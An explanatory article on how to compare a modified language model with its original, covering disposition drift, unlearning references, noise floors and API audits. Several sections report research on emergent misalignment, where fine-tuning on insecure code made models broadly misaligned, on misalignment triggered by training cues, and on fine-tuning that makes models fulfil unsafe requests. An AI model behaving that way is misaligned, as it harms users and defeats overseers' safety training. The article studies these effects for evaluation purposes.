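# Comparing a modified language model with its original: what relative evaluation should measure

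## What it means to score one model against another

Relative evaluation scores a modified language model against the model it came from. Developers constantly modify models, whether by compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, training them further for a special use, or releasing a new version under an old name. People may compare the result with the original for different reasons. A company that swaps in a compressed copy wants the same behavior for less money, a customer moving to a new version mostly wants one that is no worse, and a team that corrects a single fact wants only that fact to change. A measurement that shows whether one of these goals was met may be useless for the others.

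The baseline, or reference model, is the point of comparison, usually the original model before the change. The modified model is the one the change produced.

### How a model produces text, and how people change it

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. The whole set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The model first computes a raw score (a logit) for each token, and Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, write the step from scores to probabilities as

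$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_v(x)/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u(x)/T)}$$

where x is the text so far, z_v(x) is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a lower temperature favors the likelier tokens more heavily.

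The choice of decoding settings matters for any comparison. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations have any probability. At temperature T = 1, the baseline gives "Canberra" 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "a" 0.1, while the modified model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Under greedy decoding, both models answer "Canberra" every time. Under sampling at T = 1, the baseline produces "Sydney" in 30 replies out of 100 and the modified model in 40. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these figures to about 20 and 38, so the gap nearly doubles without any change to either model.

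A model can be modified in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Quantization stores each of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, in fewer bits. Pruning deletes weights or larger parts of the network. Knowledge editing changes a particular fact, such as who runs a company, without retraining the whole model. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of certain training data or a whole body of knowledge. A version update is whatever a provider changes between two releases, which outsiders often do not know.

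### Fidelity, capability and disposition

An absolute score measures one model against an outside standard, such as 82% of answers correct, while a relative score compares two models. The simplest relative score subtracts one model's absolute score from the other's, but the two models' outputs can also be compared directly, without an answer key. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call measures such as accuracy "capability metrics" and measures of how far a compressed model departs from its baseline "distance metrics". Accuracy can improve even as distance grows. If the baseline answers 54 to "7 × 8" and the compressed model answers 56, the compressed model is more accurate but less faithful to the baseline.

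Fidelity is how closely the modified model reproduces what the baseline does, whether or not the baseline was right. Capability is the best a model can do on tasks with a standard of success, measured by its scores. Disposition is what a model tends to do, such as refuse, hedge or flatter, as distinct from what it can do. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes dispositions as stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, which assumes nothing about what goes on inside the model.

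If a modified model gave exactly the baseline's next-token distribution after every possible prefix, it would also have the same capability and disposition. But evaluators measure fidelity as an average over a limited set of prompts, so measured fidelity, capability and disposition can each change while the other two stay the same.

- Fidelity alone: a quantized model solves the same algebra problems and refuses the same requests, but it words every solution differently. Agreement between the two texts falls, and nothing else does.
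- Capability alone: the baseline solves each problem in 200 tokens, the last of which is the answer. The modified model reproduces the first 199 and gets the last one wrong. Token agreement is 99.5%, the readiness to attempt the problems is unchanged, and the score on the test is zero.
- Disposition alone: fine-tuning makes a model refuse questions about drug doses. On a prompt set of history and algebra every reply matches the baseline's, and a differently worded request still brings out the correct dose.

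Only the numbers in the capability case are artificial. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), also by Kaplan, refers to an earlier finding that configurations can pass a threshold on token-level fidelity even though they destroy task correctness.

A model's disposition can change greatly without showing whether the model has gained or lost skill. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave the same research papers to two releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus and asked for a reviewer's rating. Under one set of instructions, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted and to rate accordingly, they accepted 92% and 12%. The study used only around two dozen papers, but the gap was at least 43 percentage points under every instruction and client software tested. Opus 5.5 is clearly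 the stricter reviewer, but acceptance rates do not measure capability, so they cannot establish whether it is the better one.

Disposition also depends on the settings used to measure it. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice in the training set. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice, at harmful shares of up to three-quarters. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a shift that grew steadily with the harmful share, which a tester using only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed.

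### The claims a comparison may have to support

The claim for a compressed copy is that it behaves the same as the baseline, and Dutta and colleagues describe such a copy as a drop-in replacement. Any difference larger than the noise floor therefore counts against it, even an improvement. The noise floor is the difference that appears when a tester compares the baseline with itself under the same procedure. No finite test can show a difference of exactly zero, so the tester declares beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then uses a formal equivalence test to assess whether the true difference lies within that margin. Equal accuracy does not establish that the models behave the same, because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out.

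"No worse" is what a provider usually means by recommending a new version, and it is one-sided. A drop larger than the declared allowance refutes it; a changed answer does not. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely in deployed systems, has a statistic that brings out the contrast:

$$D = \Pr_{x}\,[\,g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\,]$$

Here g assigns each request x an outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human, and D is the share of requests on which the outcome changed. A value of D above the noise floor refutes "the same" but not "no worse", because, as *RADE* points out, an update may change outcomes for the better. A value of zero does not establish "the same", since the content of an answer can change while the outcome is still "answered". A claim of "no worse" must also state its scope, because a version that gains three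 points in English and loses six in Swahili can pass on a mostly English test.

The claim "changed only where intended" applies to knowledge edits, unlearning and safety fine-tunes. It means that the model changed inside a boundary and stayed the same outside it, and either part can be false. Suppose an edit gives a company a new chief executive. The edit has failed if the model names the new one when asked in the editor's exact words but the old one when asked in any others. It has leaked if the model now also puts that person in charge of a competitor. Leaks can also appear far from the intended change. Kaplan cites work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code made it broadly misaligned on unrelated questions. Evaluators have to set the boundary before the test, because otherwise they could declare any surprise intended afterwards.

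The last claim is that the modified model is "better at X with an acceptable loss elsewhere". For a medical fine-tune, gaining eight points on clinical questions may be worth losing two on general arithmetic. The claim fails if the gain does not appear or if any loss exceeds its limit. If nobody stated a limit, no loss, however large, can refute it.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A dispute from the summer of 2023 shows how a test can establish one of these claims while its readers conclude that it established another. Several generations of models have since replaced the ones involved, so the figures don't describe any current system. But both sides published enough detail for anyone to redo the arithmetic.

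Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared OpenAI's March and June versions of GPT-4 (and of GPT-3.5) on identical prompts, with temperature at 0.1 to keep randomness low. In one task, they asked the model whether a number such as 17077 is prime, and told it to think step by step before answering yes or no. In the first version of the paper, from July 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts, but Zou told the magazine that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

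All 500 numbers in that first test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) point out in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that a model that always answers "yes" would therefore score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score zero, though neither can tell primes from composites. They also tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each a product of two primes with no factor below 30. The March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. They interpret this as a change in the model's default guess rather than a loss of ability, since neither version could test for primes.

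Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 composites drawn from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% to 51.1% in June (a table in the same version gives 49.6% for June). Composites correctly identified in June made up 49.9% of all questions, so correctly identified primes made up the other 1.2%, or 12 of the 500 primes. That is 2.4% of the primes, the same as in the first version. The June model scored about 50% overall because it answered "composite" to almost everything and half the numbers were composite.

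The March model's 84% could come from checking last digits rather than from real skill at recognizing primes. If the model still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have caught about 70% of the composites, far more than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because the revised paper's composites were easier. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so a rule that calls those numbers composite and all others prime would score roughly 84% on the revised test. This does not prove that the March model worked that way, but the replies that Chen and colleagues print fit the idea. The model correctly dismissed 16450 as even, then called 4323 prime after wrongly asserting that division by 3 leaves a remainder.

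Researchers disagree about how much reasoning the March model did. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its replies and judged the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at one of the same replies, on 19997, and saw a list of candidate divisors followed by an unsupported claim that none of them divides the number. They would accept written-out remainders as clear evidence of reasoning, and they concede that some replies with less than that are hard to classify. Some March replies in the paper's appendix give a quotient for every candidate, so "merely pretended", their phrase for most cases, is too strong for at least a few.

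The June version stopped writing out its steps. Its average reply on the prime questions shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9, despite the instruction to think step by step, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. A second arithmetic task in the revised paper helps to show how the change affected accuracy. It asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a given interval (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1). Between the March and June versions, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the step-by-step instruction, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. Nearly all of the apparent collapse therefore came from the June version no longer reasoning on request. This was primarily a change of disposition, though it still caused wrong answers.

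The code test went wrong differently. Chen and colleagues sent solutions to 50 easy programming problems straight to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and the share that passed fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had taken to wrapping its code in the marks that make it display neatly in a chat window, and those marks are not valid Python. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked the code for correctness. That is not quite right, since the judge does run tests, but code that fails to start cannot pass any, so the score mostly measured wrapping. The revised paper strips the extra text and scores again:

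| GPT-4 version | Passed as delivered | Passed after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 52% | 52% |
| June 2023 | 10% | 70% |

The measured change goes from a loss of 42 points to a gain of 18, and both numbers are correct. A company whose software fed the model's output directly into an interpreter had a broken product in June, even though the instruction had asked for only the code. But a programmer who copied solutions out of the chat window had a better assistant.

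The claim that the two versions are the same is therefore false. For anyone with fixed prompts and a fixed pipeline, so is the claim that the newer one is no worse. In a talk that October, however, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence of lost capability, and that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the capability out. Part of their argument was that they expected capabilities to come from a long and expensive first phase of training that providers do not repeat, while the cheap fine-tuning that follows mostly shapes behavior. That is a reason to doubt a sudden loss, but it is not a measurement, and they also say that fine-tuning can suppress capabilities. Showing that nothing was lost would have required searching for the best prompt for each version and comparing the results.

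Formatting still distorts comparisons of this kind. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual check across versions of Claude, found models adding explanations to output that was supposed to be only code, and one wrapping its results in an extra layer of metadata. The scoring program can also distort a comparison, even when the model hasn't changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) took one unmodified model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and rescored its answers to 200 grade-school math problems with a stricter rule for matching the expected answer. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 12.0%, with 91 answers changing from right to wrong and none from wrong to right.

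## Choosing the reference model and holding conditions fixed

One modified model can have several sensible baselines. Suppose a company fine-tunes release 4 of an open model on its support chats and then stores the result in 4 bits per weight. Comparing this model with release 4 at full precision measures the combined effect of both steps, while comparing it with the fine-tuned model before compression measures the effect of 4-bit storage alone. The company's customers, however, still use a product built on release 3. Only a comparison with that product shows what they will notice, but it also includes changes that came from release 4 and not from the company's own work.

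If the reference is always the previous release, it also changes with every update. When each update is allowed to score one point lower than the one before, ten updates can all pass while the tenth scores ten points below the version that started the series. Teams that test this way should keep one old version as a fixed second reference.

Two other reference models have to be trained first. One is a control model, which gets a similar but harmless modification and helps to show which part of a change caused an effect. The other, used for unlearning, is a model trained without the data to be unlearned.

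### When the original is the wrong target

When a method is meant to remove a private person's biography that a model has memorized, the proper reference is the model that would exist if the biography had never been in the training data. The original model still contains the biography, so a method that did nothing would match it perfectly.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test around this reference in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, so that no model could already know the facts. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on the whole set and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They also fine-tuned fresh copies on only the remaining authors. Such a copy, called the retain model, serves as the reference.

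The comparison uses a quantity called the truth ratio. For a question q,

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the sum runs over five wrong answers in the same format, and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. A model that has learned "historical fiction" might give the correct answer a typical probability of 0.5 per token and the wrong genres 0.1, for a ratio of 0.2. A model that never saw her biography has little reason to favor any genre, so its ratio should be closer to 1.

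Each model has a set of ratios, one for every question about the authors to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues compare the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. They call this p-value forget quality. For Llama-2-7B, it was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ before any unlearning of 20 authors. A good method should raise it until the test no longer detects a difference between the two models. With two authors to forget, none of four simple methods raised it to 0.05. With more authors to forget, some methods did, but by then the models had become useless for other questions.

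A later method, in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), reached a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors, though with only 40 questions the test can miss real differences. A worse problem is that the metric can improve while the model still reproduces the original answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the original answers less likely, to Llama-3.1-8B. The logarithm of the p-value improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited, word for word, that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues scored the original wording of the answers instead of TOFU's paraphrases, the logarithm dropped to −31.05.

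They then compared the models' outputs by drawing 100 answers per question from each model and computing how probable those answers were under the other. They also trained the retain model with three different random seeds (the number that starts a program's random choices), which shows how much models can differ when none of them has seen the data. One question was about the profession of an author's father, and one retain model's most likely answer was "a professional videographer". The three retain models gave this answer probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. After unlearning with any of five methods, its probability was below one in a million. Some of the unlearned models produced strings such as "narratives narratives narratives" instead. No method brought the unlearned model nearly as close to the reference as the retain models were to each other, and two methods moved it further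 away as unlearning went on.

Distance from the original is no better a goal than closeness to it. A model that outputs gibberish is very far from the original, but a model trained without the data would make a plausible guess.

A model may guess the right answer to a question about data it never saw. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that TOFU's retain model correctly answers a considerable share of the questions it never saw, perhaps because the invented authors resemble one another. A correct answer alone therefore does not prove that unlearning failed. *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", gives the rule that unlearning should remove the capabilities the reference lacks and keep the rest.

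The reference should differ from the original only in the missing data. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) achieves this by replaying the same stream of training text with the forget set removed. The stream also contains other new facts, which the unlearned model has to keep. Without them, anyone could "unlearn" perfectly by restoring a copy saved before the stream began. Replaying a late fine-tuning stage takes little compute, but replaying pretraining takes about as much as building the model again. For pretraining data, evaluators will usually have to approximate the reference.

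### Controls that separate causes

Comparing a modified model with its original can show that the model changed without showing which part of the modification caused the change. The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) depends on controls for this reason. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with vulnerable code and no warning, and called the resulting broad misalignment "emergent misalignment". Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards for showing interesting behavior, and 6% of the time on 48 questions registered in advance.

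With only the original for comparison, this result has at least three explanations. Any fine-tuning might weaken a model's safety training, training on thousands of coding exercises might do so in particular, or the vulnerabilities in the code might be responsible. Betley and colleagues therefore trained two controls, one on secure code and one on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither control showed the effect. The secure-code control shows that training on code was not enough to cause it. The educational control suggests that vulnerable code was not enough either, and that the effect depended on the user not having asked for such code.

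The change from the original splits into two parts:

$$\text{insecure} - \text{original} = (\text{secure} - \text{original}) + (\text{insecure} - \text{secure})$$

Suppose the original model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time, a control trained on secure code 4%, and a model trained on insecure code 20%. The total change is 19 percentage points, but only 16 of them come from the insecure content. Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment as the difference from the secure-code control, because they find that training on secure code also does some damage. One of their prompts asks DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote a threat at gunpoint.

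A control is most useful when it differs from the modified model in only one respect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had GPT-4o write both correct and insecure responses to the same original requests, so the two training sets differ only in the responses. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) includes the original, a secure-code version and an insecure-code version for each of four model families, with the same training recipe within each family. A reader can therefore calculate both the change from the original to the secure-code version and the change from the secure-code version to the insecure-code version.

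A control model can also seem unaffected by its training when it isn't. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data does give misaligned answers when the test prompt contains cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task is educational. The educational framing seems to have confined the effect to contexts that the original test questions did not include.

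### What has to stay the same

Both models should run under the same conditions, apart from the modification itself.

- Chat template: the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A model can perform badly simply because the markers are not the ones it learned. If fine-tuning introduced a new template, testers should use each model's own template and state that they are comparing a model and template together.
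- System prompt: the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. With one that asked for answers inside a Python template, 25.0% were.
- Decoding settings: temperature can widen or narrow the gap between two models, as it did in the Canberra example.
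- Token limit: a reply that reaches the limit before it gets to the answer counts as wrong. If fine-tuning makes a model wordier, a tight limit makes it look less capable.
- Tools: a model that can run code or search the web can solve problems that it would otherwise fail. Search results also change from day to day, so testers should record them and give both models the same ones.
- Numerical precision: the number format and the software that runs the model should match, unless they are the change under test.
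- Answer extraction: the rule that finds the final answer in a reply can outweigh any real difference, as when one score on the math test GSM8K moved from 0.232 to 0.566 after a change in the answer filter alone.
- Judge: if a language model grades the replies, its version and instructions must stay fixed. When Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the same completions again, 94% of the scores were identical. Its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A fixed judge can still be biased toward one model's style.

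Comparing both models under identical settings is appropriate for a customer who will change only the model. A test of capability needs a good prompt for each model, as in the GPT-4 dispute, because a prompt refined on the baseline may put the modified model at a disadvantage.

### Measuring the noise floor

Measuring the noise floor takes at least two runs of the baseline, with the second scored as though it came from a modified model. Several repeat runs are better than one, because a single pair of runs may happen to agree. The repeat runs should also use the conditions planned for the modified model, such as its hardware and batch size.

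Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but not all noise, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding discards each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Software that serves many users processes their requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions inside the model.

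Wu and Xu measured the consequences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They put 500 questions to the model on a single GPU, under nine combinations of software and number format, and recorded which first token was most likely. Repeating a run under exactly the same conditions reproduced the scores perfectly in all nine cases, at least on the 25 questions they repeated. The differences appeared when they changed one condition:

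| What changed | Questions with a different first token |
|---|---|
| Attention software, in 32-bit arithmetic | 0 of 500 |
| 32-bit to FP16 arithmetic | 3 of 500 |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in BF16 | 5 of 500 |
| Serving software, in BF16 | 5 of 500 |
| 32-bit to BF16 arithmetic | 9 of 500 |
| BF16 weights to 8-bit weights | 18 of 500 |
| Attention software, in BF16 | 40 of 500 |

FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 keeps fewer digits. Attention is the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens, and one of the two attention programs rounds its intermediate results more often. In BF16, switching between the programs changed more than twice as many first tokens as 8-bit compression did, though few people would consider the switch a modification. If a compression test also switched attention programs, most of the difference it measured could come from the switch.

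Apart from the setup with the attention program that rounds heavily, every change in FP16 and BF16 fell on the 39 questions where the top two tokens' scores were less than 0.25 apart. A test set with many near-ties therefore has a higher noise floor, and a tester has to measure that floor on the same prompts as the comparison.

A tester also cannot subtract the floor from the result, because some changes overlap or cancel. Going from 32-bit arithmetic to BF16 changed 9 first tokens, and going from BF16 to 8-bit weights changed 18, but going directly from 32-bit to 8-bit changed 22 rather than 27. It is safer to report the floor and the result side by side.

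These figures cover only the first token on one GPU. Using different types of hardware adds further variation, and two replies can also diverge at any later token.

### Repeating the modification

Comparing the baseline with itself cannot show how much of a result came from chance in the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so a different seed produces a slightly different model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how much safety scores vary when nothing seemingly important changes in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

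They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general collections of instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. They used versions of the collections without safety-related questions, and cut the larger one so that each had 14,624 examples. They trained each model on each collection with five seeds, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Together with a control experiment, this produced 150 copies. They gave each copy the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, and used another language model to judge whether it fulfilled them. A copy's harmfulness score is the share of requests it fulfilled.

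Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in every case, even though the training data was harmless, but the size of the increase was much less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. A developer who trained one model with a new safety measure and one without could see a gap that large even if the measure did nothing.

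Repeating the test on a single copy of a model, at a temperature of 0.7, also changed the score. The same fine-tuned Llama refused a request for abuse aimed at Asian students in one run and wrote the abuse in another. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so an estimate of random variation based only on the original can be too low. Testers should repeat the evaluation on the modified model as well.

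The effect of temperature was hard to determine for the same reason. On average, Llama fulfilled more unsafe requests at 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral showed no clear difference. But Llama's ranges across seeds at the two temperatures overlapped so much that someone who ran only one seed might have concluded otherwise.

In the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own. The model was still fine-tuned, but most of what was new in the data was gone. Harmfulness scores were much lower than with the human-written answers. After one pass on the Dolly questions the model was safer than the original, though by the end of training it was slightly less safe. The damage seems to come mainly from the content or format of the answers.

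A smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, had the opposite result. The fine-tuned models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, and the service's log records a check against usage policies. If they are right, the original and modified models differ by more than the customer's training data, and the customer cannot separate the effects of that data from those of the safeguards.

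The study covers small open models, English prompts and one main safety test, so 9 points is not a general estimate of seed noise. But Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar in larger models. They trained each of 12 open models with two seeds, and in three of them emergent misalignment was statistically significant with only one seed. On a ten-point scale, the insecure-code version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse than the secure-code control with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, and only the larger gap was significant.

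How much of the experiment to repeat depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether one particular copy is safe to release can test that copy several times, and how other runs of the same modification would have turned out is irrelevant. But a claim about a method, such as "fine-tuning on this data makes models less safe", is about all the models the method might produce. A single modified model is only one sample of those, however many prompts it answers, so testing the claim requires repeating both the modification and the control with different seeds.

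### Checking which model an API serves

Many testers reach the baseline only through an API, a service that takes prompts over the internet and returns replies. The provider may have compressed the model, added a hidden watermark to its text or set up the decoding wrongly, and may not say so. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a way to check for such changes. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

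Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a single prompt it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where y and y′ are independent replies from the trusted copy P, z and z′ are independent replies from the API Q, and k measures how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both replies have the same token. If the API serves the same model, replies match across the two sources as often as within each source, and the MMD is zero.

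Suppose each reply is a single word, either "yes" or "no". The trusted copy returns each word half the time, while the API returns "yes" 90% of the time. Two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5, two from the API with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32.

The measure compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model writes "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability and another writes "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability, the two models use each word equally often at each position. The MMD is therefore zero, even though the models never produce the same reply. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because measures that can detect any difference need far more samples.

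Even for identical models, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) estimated from a finite number of replies will rarely be exactly zero. The test therefore draws both sets of replies from the trusted copy 1,000 times and records the MMD each time. These values are the noise floor, since they show how large the MMD gets by chance. The test flags an API whose MMD exceeds 95% of them.

In trials with known alterations, 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each gave the test a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The test is weaker on plain text, which is what most APIs return instead of tokens. On Llama-3.1 8B, the plain-text version always detected 4-bit compression, but it detected watermarking only 32% of the time and 8-bit compression 7% of the time. That 7% is barely above the test's 5% false alarm rate, so passing the test is almost no evidence about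 whether the provider uses 8-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models, in the summer of 2024. Because full precision and 16-bit precision are both common, they flagged a service only if it differed from both, and they used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. They still flagged 11 of the 31, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The audit does not show what the providers had changed, and their services may have changed since. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose four services all passed, and says that the company did not see the results before publication.

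With a closed model such as GPT or Claude, outsiders have no trusted copy of the original. They can still save replies on the day they choose the baseline and compare later replies with them, which shows whether the service has changed since then. The choice of prompts affects what such a check can find. Eleven of the 31 services failed, but only eight of those failed on prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. The other three failed only on programming tasks or general instructions.

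## Building the shared prompt set

A comparison between two models holds only for the kind of prompts tested, as the audit of Llama services showed. Nobody can test every prompt, so testers draw a sample, and the result applies to the population they sampled, such as English trivia questions or last month's support chats.

Both models also have to answer the same prompts. Suppose the baseline gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the modified model gets 80 right out of a different 100. The scores match, but the second set may have been easier, and a tester can't tell which answers changed. With a shared set, the tester can compare the two models' replies to each question.

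### Targets, near neighbours and remote prompts

A useful prompt set has three strata, sorted by what the modification should do to each prompt:

- Target prompts are those whose replies the modification should change.
- Near neighbours resemble the targets closely enough for the change to spill over.
- Remote prompts have nothing to do with the change, so their replies should stay the same.

If an edit changes who the model names as a company's chief executive, the targets are questions about who runs the company, worded in many ways. A question about who runs its main competitor is a near neighbour, and a question about the boiling point of water is remote. A compressed copy has no targets, because every reply should stay the same.

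Some near neighbours should change too, and a tester who expects them all to stay the same will count correct changes as leaks. If the new chief executive is Danish, the answer to "What nationality is the head of the company?" should change with the edit, but the year the company was founded should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a test, RippleEdits, that separates these cases. It checks that the model applies the edit to implied facts, two-step questions and other names for the same subject, and leaves unrelated facts about the subject unchanged. It also checks that the model keeps other valid answers, so that adding one board member does not delete the rest.

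Researchers who edit models use "locality" or "specificity" to mean the absence of unwanted spillover. *SCAN* (2026) shows the usual measurements: whether the edit works in its original wording, whether it works in other wordings, whether answers outside its scope stay the same, and whether scores hold up on a general test such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the editing method ROME and CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. CounterFact's neighbour prompts are about other subjects that share the edited subject's old answer. If an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, for example, they are about other things in Paris. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found that these prompts were too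 easy. After such an edit, just mentioning the Louvre could make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They therefore put the edited statement in front of each neighbour prompt and measured how often the model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the new one.

On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the score after a ROME edit was 0.79 with the original prompts and 0.33 with the new ones. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, perhaps because models tend to repeat recent text in the prompt. The gap between the two models grew from 0.04 to 0.30. Without the unedited model's score on the new prompts, a reader would have attributed the whole drop to the edit. The new prompts also moved a simple form of fine-tuning from joint last of three methods to first.

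### Near neighbours in unlearning

In unlearning, the targets form the forget set, and what the model should keep forms the retain set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers often make the two sets so different that their results look better than they are. In practice, the two overlap. For example, a question about Botox for migraines is ordinary medicine, but it is closely related to material about bioweapons that a developer may want removed.

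*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured all three strata separately for 12 methods of removing hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. By the study's measure of change, DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, shifted the model by 7.60% on the forget set, 17.82% on adjacent text that the model should have kept, and relatively little on generic text. A test with only forget and generic prompts would have missed the largest change. RMU, the best-localized method, shifted the model by 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on adjacent text and 0.24% on generic text. But RMU barely changed Qwen3-32B, and on Zephyr-7B it changed adjacent text more than the forget set, so a tester cannot assume that a method's results on one model will hold on another.

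General benchmarks miss this kind of damage. In *RA²* (2026), changing one setting of an unlearning method lowered the score on forget-adjacent questions from 41.77 to 36.95 but barely changed the ordinary MMLU score.

How to pick the neighbours is less settled. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes three kinds used in earlier work. If the model should forget that Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence, facts about Florence are direct neighbours, and facts about people with a similar background are indirect ones. The third kind is questions with the same sentence structure, which earlier researchers found were affected most. *Opt-Out* (2024) uses a repeatable method. For each person to be forgotten, it selects ten other people whose Wikipedia pages link to that person's page and are linked from it, with page views as a further filter. This filter favours famous people, whom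 the model probably read a lot about, so the test may underestimate how fragile facts about obscure neighbours are.

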